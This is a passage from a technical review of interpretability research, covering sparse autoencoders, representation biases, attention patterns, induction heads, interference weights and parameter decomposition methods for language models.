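Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders on real language models with deliberately handicapped ones, including a version whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The handicapped autoencoders scored close to the normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding single latents that track a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The 0.8 limit still leaves considerable room for learning, and the editing score fell to about 0.6 when the directions were completely fixed. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general, which seems right. Interpretable latents are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what the network uses.

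The data used to train a sparse autoencoder also affects which features it captures. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on general text and one on chat conversations. They tried to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The general-text autoencoder needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat one. An autoencoder trained on conversations run through the base model, before any chat training, also captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on general text run through the chat model. The study covers one small model with one autoencoder per setting, but it suggests that an autoencoder trained on familiar data may lack the features that govern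 behaviour on unfamiliar data.

### Large signals and important ones

An autoencoder minimises squared error, so it gains most by capturing features that account for a lot of variance. In the x² layer, variance was a poor guide to what mattered. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found the same in trained networks.

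They gave a four-layer network 32 binary inputs and trained it to report two features. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, as measured on new inputs, and computed each answer from the last hidden layer in the same way. To measure how strongly that layer represented a feature, the researchers predicted its activations h from the feature's value by linear regression and calculated

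R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the prediction, h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over inputs. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*. When the researchers kept only the two largest principal components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but could only guess at the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

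Both features affected the network's answers. Adding a vector along either feature's direction reversed the network's answers for that feature without affecting the other, unless the vector was very large. The hard feature, which had the weaker signal, needed a smaller vector to reverse its answers.

The gap between how strongly networks represent easy and hard features comes partly from the order of learning. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arises because networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads its representation over more directions in activation space. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour even though they learned colour faster, so the bias doesn't always favour the easier feature.

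Lampinen and colleagues also found a problem with comparing whole layers, as was done to separate generalising networks from memorising ones. Two networks that computed the same hard features could appear less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features.

If a network relies on a weakly represented feature only for difficult inputs, a summary of its activations that keeps only the strong signals will look accurate on ordinary data but fail on the difficult inputs. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may explain why, in earlier work, simplified transformers that kept only the main components of queries and keys worked on familiar data but not on harder tests.

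Intervening on the network doesn't fully solve this. An experiment can confirm that a candidate feature affects behaviour, but researchers usually find their candidates with the same methods that favour strong signals. A forceful intervention may also mask other mechanisms, or trigger one that the network doesn't normally use. A computation need not leave readable activations, even if every step is systematic. The 2025 follow-up gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while it stays encrypted, where the intermediate values are designed to be unreadable. This is too slow for most practical uses, and nothing suggests that trained networks work this way.

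### Tests on practical tasks

An imperfect dictionary might still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether one could help a detector generalise. The detectors had to identify harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. The test set used prompt sources and jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data. The team expected a detector based on a few meaningful latents to transfer better than an ordinary linear probe, which can rely on any accidental pattern in the activations.

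Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also transferred less well when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently lost relevant information. These findings and similar results elsewhere led the team to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

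The successful probe read only activations, so the result counts against this way of decomposing them, not against using activations at all. (Probes don't always transfer this well, as the price task with a new currency showed.) *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found no way of adding autoencoders to standard methods that consistently improved on them.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect decomposition might fail the DeepMind test. He argued that the test examined whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few human concepts, and that this could be false however good the autoencoder was. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the conclusion rested on several failed applications, and that such a wide gap still suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concept. Marks's point makes a bad detector weaker evidence of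 a bad dictionary of latents, but it gives no new reason to expect such a dictionary to help predict behaviour on new inputs.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the disappointing results mostly involve concepts researchers already had in mind, and that autoencoders are much better at discovering unexpected ones. The DeepMind project offers some support, as its autoencoders exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI also use autoencoders to look for the causes of bad outputs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can find accidental patterns in data about as well as autoencoders can. An autoencoder used this way produces hypotheses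 about a network, which other experiments have to test.

### What other layers and the inputs can supply

The Apollo researchers acknowledge that their argument is not conclusive. They propose including more information in the analysis about what the network does with its activations. In the x² layer, the derivative of the output with respect to the ten activations is c at every input, so a single backward pass finds the direction that principal component analysis missed.

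Several methods already use information from beyond one layer. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for several layers. End-to-end training adjusts an autoencoder so that the network's final output changes as little as possible when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

Standard transcoders and crosscoders do not remove all the difficulties. If a layer merely rotates the plane containing the unused curve, the curve is present before and after the layer, so a transcoder or crosscoder will still describe it. Their training objective also does not favour separating colour from shape if the compounds are sparser in every layer.

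Some critics accept the four cases but deny that they matter much. If an autoencoder finds "red square" where the network uses "red" and "square", a person still learns which concepts are present, and could work out the effect of redness by combining the effects of the compounds. That may be enough to understand how the network handles familiar objects, but predicting what it will do with a new combination depends on knowing how it divides up the concepts.

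The Apollo researchers also reply that a plain list of neuron values contains all the same information, and that anyone who must consult later computations to find the features has conceded their argument. This is a fair defence of their claim about single layers in isolation. It doesn't show that activations in the broad sense are insufficient, because transcoders and crosscoders also learn from recorded activations, taken from more than one place in the network. Derivatives and end-to-end training use more than recorded activations, since both send signals through the network's weights. Apollo was also working on a more radical alternative, decomposing the weights directly.

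But weights alone don't show what a unit's inputs represent, and activations are the natural way to find out. The weights (1, 0) show that the first unit in this section follows x₁ regardless of x₂, but not that x₁ represents the shape of a cow. To learn that, someone has to look at the inputs that make x₁ large. A classifier with the same weights could be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another, and studying the weights alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

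## What do attention patterns add?

An autoencoder trained on one layer's activations can miss directions that later computations use. Some of these directions are easy to find from attention heads, because each head's weights determine which directions of the residual stream it reads. Researchers first used attention patterns to explain individual outputs, which started a long dispute. More recently, they have used them to predict how models will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

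### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head's four weight matrices act in pairs. Substituting the formulas for the query and key into the score gives

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

and the head adds this vector to position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, with W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK, the query-key matrix, governs where the head looks, and W_OV, the output-value matrix, what it copies. (Heads aren't the only way to divide an attention layer, since one can also split up its weight matrices, and some researchers treat attention to a prompt as a temporary change to the weights.)

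The pattern A contains no information about the layer's W_OV, so it can be badly misleading. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to one position and 0.1 to another. The value vector is (0.02, 0) at the first position and (3, 4) at the second, and W_O leaves both unchanged. The first position contributes (0.018, 0) to the output and the second contributes (0.3, 0.4), which is about 28 times as long. Anyone looking only at the pattern would think the first position mattered more. Even a long value vector may have no effect if later layers don't use the direction it points in.

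### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism built from these parts is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, it attends to the token that followed the previous B and copies it, so the model predicts C. This requires two heads in different layers.

The earlier head is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before and adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the residual stream. The third position started as e_C, the vector for C, and now holds e_C + W_OV e_B, or roughly "C, preceded by B".

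In the later layer, the induction head computes a query at the final position, which holds B. Its score for the third position includes the term

e_Bᵀ W_QK W_OV e_B / √d

where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head and W_QK to the induction head. If the product W_QK W_OV is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and different tokens have nearly orthogonal vectors, this term is large only when the two tokens match. Suppose the score is 4 at the third position and 0 at the other four. The induction head then gives a weight of about 0.93 to the third position and 0.017 to each of the others. Its own output-value matrix copies C from there and makes C the likely next token.

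This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are, so it should also work on sequences unlike those in training. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) tested this with small attention-only transformers. Each 64-token training sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice. The unfamiliar test sequences had repeated segments of 25 tokens and a different distribution of tokens.

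A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common. A two-layer model began the same way, but after about 2,000 training steps its errors fell sharply on both familiar and unfamiliar sequences. At about the same time, its first head began attending to the previous token and the product W_QK W_OV developed a strong diagonal, as the mechanism requires.

In the same experiment, the model didn't learn the general rule within 20,000 steps when the repeated segments came from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740. With small pools it could memorise the segments instead, and its attention patterns then looked very different. Varied data apparently made the general mechanism easier to learn than a long list of segments.

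Song and colleagues also disabled 50 induction heads in each of several large language models and tested them on two language tasks, one of which was labelling words as sports, plants or animals after seeing examples. Accuracy hardly changed on the ordinary versions of the tasks. When arbitrary symbols replaced the usual names or labels, disabling the induction heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling 50 random heads did. The researchers suggest that models can rely on memorised facts for the ordinary prompts but need induction heads for those with arbitrary symbols. Induction heads can also matter on familiar material. In Llama 2 70B, disabling 250 of them cut accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 59% to 1%, while disabling 250 random heads cut it only to 50%.

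### The dispute over attention as explanation

The attention pattern of an induction head is easy to interpret because we also know what the head copies. People who justified a model's predictions by highlighting words with high attention usually didn't know what information the model took from those words. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then apply a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and a very different attention pattern should give a different prediction.

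Jain and Wallace found that attention did not reliably match how sensitive the output was to each word. The rank correlation between attention and a measure of this sensitivity averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball. Changing the attention pattern also did not reliably change the output. For one negative review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste". When they substituted a pattern that attended to "was" instead, the network still gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning clearly negative.

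This is probably because the vector at "was" already contained information about the surrounding words. In simpler networks that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. The problem should also affect transformers, since each position in the residual stream collects information from other positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative patterns didn't come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had constructed a separate pattern for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. An attention layer learns together with the other layers, so replacing its output breaks the connection that made the pattern informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a pattern can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

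The first test was whether the networks needed learned attention or did as well with uniform attention, which weights every word equally. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with uniform attention. Changing the pattern could hardly matter on that task, so the news results can't show whether attention patterns matter in general. On medical records of patients with and without diabetes, uniform attention reduced the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

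Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the new patterns differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had constructed. To compare how useful the patterns were, they used each set to weight the words in a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original patterns, 0.863 with uniform ones and 0.700 with the new ones. The original patterns also did better than the new ones on two of the other three datasets, and about equally well on the third, which concerned types of anaemia.

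Trained attention therefore often identifies words that are informative on their own. This is a weaker claim than the one Jain and Wallace attacked, because it doesn't show how the original network used those words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that "explanation" in this debate mostly meant a faithful list of the most important input words, and recommends saliency methods, which are designed to produce such lists. It remains unclear from this work whether attention patterns can predict behaviour on new kinds of input.

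### Many patterns for one task

Jain and Wallace's alternative patterns were artificial, but models trained in the ordinary way can also solve the same task with very different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. For example, [()] is allowed but ([)] isn't. To predict a closing bracket, a model must know the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. One would naturally expect a head to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

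Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a pattern. They assume that the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and its depth of nesting. In the second layer, let s_o and s_c be the attention scores for an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket, and v_o and v_c their value vectors. Before normalisation, each bracket contributes exp(s)v. For the model to predict optimally at every length, each matched pair must cancel:

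exp(s_o) v_o + exp(s_c) v_c = 0

(This ignores a component of the vectors that normalisation removes.)

To see why, insert β copies of a matched pair into a string and let p be the contribution of everything else. The total is

p + β[exp(s_o) v_o + exp(s_c) v_c]

If the bracketed sum isn't zero, it dominates the total for large β. Normalisation then rescales the total to a fixed length, which shrinks p's contribution towards zero. But p contains the information about which bracket is still open, so the model must eventually make mistakes.

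Many patterns meet this condition. The two brackets must receive equal attention if v_c = −v_o, while the closing bracket must receive half as much as the opening one if v_c = −2v_o. Even uniform attention can work, because the matched pairs cancel and later computations can recover the unmatched bracket from what remains. The uniform pattern then contains no information about nesting, even though the model handles nesting perfectly.

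Wen and colleagues found no sign that training favoured the natural pattern. They trained two-layer, one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, and all reached at least 97% accuracy on similar strings. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on one string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it. Randomly generated patterns differed by 2.85, so the trained patterns were almost as varied as random ones. The variation fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer in a particular form.

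The cancellation condition was a better guide to generalisation than the appearance of the attention pattern. Models further from meeting the condition tended to do worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Training models with a penalty for changing their predictions when balanced brackets were added before a string brought them closer to cancellation and improved their accuracy on long strings. Checking for cancellation requires both the attention scores and the value vectors.

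Inspecting a single weight matrix has a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers computing different functions can share any chosen matrix, at least when both are pruned from one much larger random network. They acknowledge that researchers can still understand a particular model by studying how its parts work together.

### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

Attention patterns may still be a good clue to the algorithm in the models that training produces, even if they don't reveal it in every possible model. Li and colleagues tested this with the 270 bracket classifiers described earlier, whose strings contain only one type of bracket. The counting rule requires only that a string have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires at least as many opening as closing brackets up to every position in the string. Half the training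 strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The unfamiliar strings, such as `)(`, satisfied only the counting rule.

The models had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer and three strengths of weight decay, which discourages large weights. Each combination had 15 random variants. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 unexpectedly accepted any unfamiliar string that started with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule came from a mechanism that formed early in training and that the model later learned to suppress, but only on familiar strings.

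To make a forecast, they examined attention from the end-of-string marker, where the model gives its answer. They called position j a violation if o(j) < c(j), so the string `()))` has violations at positions 3 and 4. A head tracks violations in a string if a threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contain both violations and other positions.

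Almost all the models with hierarchical heads had violation-detecting heads, sign-matching heads, or both. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the final position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to non-violations. The unfamiliar strings all end with equal counts, so a head that keeps matching signs will attend more to non-violations on them.

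Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to follow the nesting rule on most unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head. The rest may have used nearly uniform attention, which can be enough to recognise nesting.

Li and colleagues also compared several predictors on models held out from the analysis. The table shows how well each predictor ranks nesting models above the others, where guessing would score 0.5. A training setting here means a combination of depth and weight decay.

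| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Forecasts based on how similar models had turned out were better than forecasts based on attention patterns. Attention was more useful when the training settings were new. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the attention to the end of the string, did at least as well as the heads chosen for their connection to nesting. These statistics had to be calibrated on models whose behaviour was already known, but forecasting evidently doesn't require interpreting what the heads are doing.

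Another study used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", a model should move the main verb's auxiliary to the front. In the training data, the main verb's auxiliary was always the first one, so a model could also learn to move the first auxiliary.

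The researchers looked in the first three layers for a head that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of ordinary sentences, and found one in 59 of the 79 models. The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that about 45 of these 59 models mostly chose the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The head's presence was therefore informative about how a model would generalise, but far from conclusive.

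### Prediction without causation

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads in the bracket models carried out the rules they predicted. They made every head attend equally to all the positions available to it and left the rest of the model unchanged. Models with heads that detected violations on the unfamiliar strings then followed the nesting rule less, while models with heads that matched signs on those strings followed it more. So although both types of head were associated with nesting, the violation-detecting heads supported it and the sign-matching heads suppressed it. The researchers found the same effects when they changed one head at a time, and when they replaced each attention pattern with its average.

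Prediction and causation conflict less than this suggests. The ablation result comes from grouping heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have seen. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead grouped heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. The heads used for the forecast therefore seem to have supported the rule on average, although some worked against it.

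Ablation reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Testing on ordinary strings alone would have made the attention patterns seem unimportant. Li and colleagues suggest that other mechanisms compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on unfamiliar data. Song and colleagues' results with arbitrary symbols are consistent with this explanation. In the question-formation models, ablating the predictive heads changed behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so these heads predicted the rule without noticeably supporting or suppressing it.

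An attention pattern can predict which rule a model follows without implementing that rule, if both result from the same learning process. When a model learns to track nesting depth, many heads gain access to that information, including some that don't help produce the final answer. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for sign-matching heads, which they think may be side effects of learning the nesting rule or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They argue that forecasting behaviour is worthwhile even when the signal doesn't cause the behaviour.

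This seems right for forecasting, but such a forecast depends on the correlation continuing to hold, and a new training method could produce the heads without the rule. Finding the correlation also took many models with known behaviour, and nobody can train hundreds of versions of a frontier model to do that. In earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues, causal directions usually predicted correct answers better than a probe did. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because Huang and colleagues compared different prompts to one model, whereas Li and colleagues compared different models.

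Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, looked for predictive attention patterns in larger models by comparing different inputs to the same model. They used StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They treated each attention pattern as an image, trained a vision model to fill in its missing parts, and used the vision model to group each head's patterns into clusters. A classifier then predicted from the clusters whether the StarCoder2 model had completed a piece of Java code correctly.

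The classifier's accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on the ends of lines and much worse on variable names and text strings. Katzy and colleagues then disabled some of the heads that had most influenced the classifier. On 2,000 completions, half of them originally wrong, this produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers. Disabling a few heads helped whether their patterns had indicated correct answers or errors, so a head's value to the classifier was again weak evidence of its role in the model. Disabling too many, usually a few hundred, made all the correct completions wrong.

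### Why a head attends where it does

All these studies take the attention pattern as given and don't explain it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way to trace a score back to the features that produce it. They use sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into feature directions v with activations a. Apart from bias and error terms, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, with f at the query position and g at the key position:

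sᵢⱼ ≈ Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (v_fᵀ W_QK v_g) / √d

To find out what the attention does, they also calculate how much of a source feature's influence on a target feature in the next layer passes through each head:

a_source a_target (v_targetᵀ W_OV v_source) × attention weight

This handles the earlier example correctly. If the output-value term is close to zero, an attention weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing.

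In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku read a passage about "Aunt Sally" and had to predict the name after a later "Aunt". The heads that retrieved "Sally" had high attention scores partly because of a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from those heads' keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads took over when some stopped attending.

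In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others did so when it didn't. Reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model worked out the answer and then compared it with the one given. The mechanism found in the banana example thus helped explain answers about arithmetic, although the researchers tested only a few examples.

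The method explains attention scores more fully than attention patterns, because the softmax normalises scores across positions and a position may receive most of the attention only because the others scored low. The method also depends on sparse autoencoders, which may not find the features a model uses. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional signals that pass between tokens and cause attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

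Feature-level analysis also shows how induction can extend beyond exact repetition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same Claude model that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query-key part matches the sounds of the two words, and the output-value part copies the line break. Other heads match opposites or words across languages. The copying is as literal as in the A B C example, but the heads match features of the tokens, so they can match pairs of words that never appeared together in training.

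The tokens alone don't always show what a head has matched. In a passage about Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of that "a". The later head tended to attend to places that didn't belong with the current place. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The "a" carried information from elsewhere in the text, as "was" probably did in the film review.

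### A failure predicted from attention

Researchers have also predicted a specific error by analysing activations and attention together. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word will fit.

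Some early heads use attention to estimate the count. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output therefore depends on how far the current token is into the line, with a correction for unusually short or long tokens. Different heads make this shift at different distances from the line break, and together they give a more precise count.

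The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line. The model represents line widths on a similar curve. In the residual stream, matching counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The query-key matrix of a "boundary head" rotates the curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

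This explains why the same head works for many line widths and why the counts need more than one dimension. If the model represented each number along a single direction, the query-key product would grow with each number and couldn't peak when the two were close. Several boundary heads peak at different distances from the end of the line, so their combined output indicates how much space is left.

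Gurnee and colleagues looked for a weakness by examining how the counting heads behaved on other kinds of text. Heads that normally attended from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to the characters @@ in listings of changes to computer code, where it can make sense to restart the count at @@. When the researchers inserted @@ into ordinary prose without changing line lengths, the heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

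They then inserted 180 different two-character strings into the same prompt. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and the more a string diverted the heads' attention, the more it tended to reduce the probability of a line break. This is a demanding test of an explanation because the researchers used the model's internals to choose an unusual input that would cause a particular error. The activations showed how the model represented the count, while the attention patterns suggested what would disrupt it. But the researchers could choose that input only after seeing how the heads behaved on code, and the main test used variations of a single prompt.

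Luger and colleagues later found that one of the heads that measure line width also has unrelated roles, linking the parts of long words and the parts of years such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". The attention patterns and feature pairs they examined suggested that the head links the parts of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in the same prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

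## What does taking the weights apart add?

Recordings of activations and attention cover only the inputs someone has run through the network, so an account based on them can fail on other inputs, as happened with the head that links the parts of years. If researchers could describe what the weights compute, the description would also hold for untested inputs, including ones very unlike the training data, because the weights are the same for every input.

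But weights are hard to interpret. Even a small language model has tens of millions of them, and each one matters only through the neurons it connects, which may respond to several unrelated things. Neurons may be less of an obstacle than many researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. But even when two units have clear meanings, a large connection between them may have no function.

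### Interference weights

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a layer has to pass three features to three separate outputs through only two dimensions. The best arrangement spaces the three directions 120 degrees apart. The effective connection between a feature and an output is the dot product of their directions, which is 1 for the matching pair and −0.5 for the others. The task doesn't require the −0.5 connections, which exist only because two dimensions are too few to keep three directions at right angles.

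When one feature is active, the outputs are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and a ReLU turns these into the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). When two features are active, each of their outputs falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Interference can therefore be harmless on combinations that are common in training but cause errors on rare ones.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for connections of this kind in a trained model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and replaced its multilayer perceptron with a transcoder. Then they multiplied out the matrices to find the direct effect of each token, position and feature on the others and on the output, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights". The largest one from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

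To separate useful connections from interference, they measured each weight's effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to the output scores of all tokens, Var_p is the variance under the model's output probabilities p, and E averages over training text. A second measure, helpfulness, is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and it was harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved plausible upper-case continuations up the list, such as the E that completes ACETYLCHOLINE.

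Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The model that remained was still not simple, because the helpful virtual weights outnumbered the model's original weights. A virtual weight's size did not reliably indicate whether it helped, since both helpful and harmful ones occurred at every magnitude.

Both measures are averages over training text, so they give only limited support for a description meant to hold for every input. The "utions" connection has little effect on that text because other parts of the model outweigh it. They might not outweigh it on unfamiliar text, and a description that had dismissed the connection as noise would then be wrong.

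### Splitting the weights into pieces

Apollo Research was developing an alternative, parameter decomposition, when its researchers argued against decomposing activations alone. The method is meant to split a network's weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights, with the network needing only a few of the parts on any one input.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Each part was a full set of weights for the network. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, added up the k most important parts and ran the network again with only those. Training adjusted the parts so that this second run gave the original output, while a penalty kept each part's matrices close to low rank. The method worked on toy models, but every part took as much memory as the original network, gradients often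 estimate importance poorly, and the researchers had to choose k almost exactly right without knowing the right value in advance.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed these drawbacks in June 2025. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction of the input, v_c, and contributes to the output along one direction, u_c. A gradient step on a single example has the same form. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share dimensions.

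A small extra network then estimates each piece's causal importance on the current input x, a number g_c(x) between 0 and 1. If the importance is 1, the piece must stay. If it is 0, removing any fraction of the piece should make no difference. To test this, the method multiplies each piece by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1, and runs the network with the altered weights W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ. The reconstruction loss measures how far the output has moved:

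L_recon = D(f(x; W), f(x; W′))

For language models, D is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of output probabilities. Without a further penalty, the importance network could make this loss small by calling every piece important. The importance loss prevents that. Averaged over the N token positions in a batch, it is

L_imp = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_c g_c(xₙ)ᵖ

with p a positive constant. This version recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some on which the earlier method struggled.

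The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Alongside random values of r_c, they use values that an optimiser chooses to make the reconstruction loss as large as possible. They also add a penalty on pieces that are important too often:

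L_freq = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_c g_c(xₙ)ᵖ log₂(1 + Σₖ g_c(xₖ)ᵖ)

Suppose one piece does two unrelated jobs and has importance 1 at four positions for each job. It adds 8 to the sum in L_imp, and so would two separate pieces. In L_freq the combined piece adds 8 log₂ 9, or about 25, while separate pieces add 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 19. Training therefore favours splitting it. The full loss is

L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_stoch + β₃L_imp + β₄L_freq + β₅L_Δ

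L_adv and L_stoch are the reconstruction losses with adversarial and random values, and the β's set how much each term counts. L_Δ penalises the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. VPD keeps any remaining difference as an extra piece, so that the pieces add up exactly to the original weights, but it requires the network to work without that extra piece.

### Why the ablations are adversarial

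A simpler test would remove all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once and check that the output stays the same, but it can miss errors that cancel. Suppose the importance network marks as unimportant 50 pieces that each raise a token's score by 1 and 50 that each lower it by 1. Removing all 100 changes nothing, so the decomposition passes even though each piece affects the output. Removing a random fraction of each piece would typically change the score by about 3. An optimiser can keep the 50 that raise the score and remove the rest, changing the score by 50.

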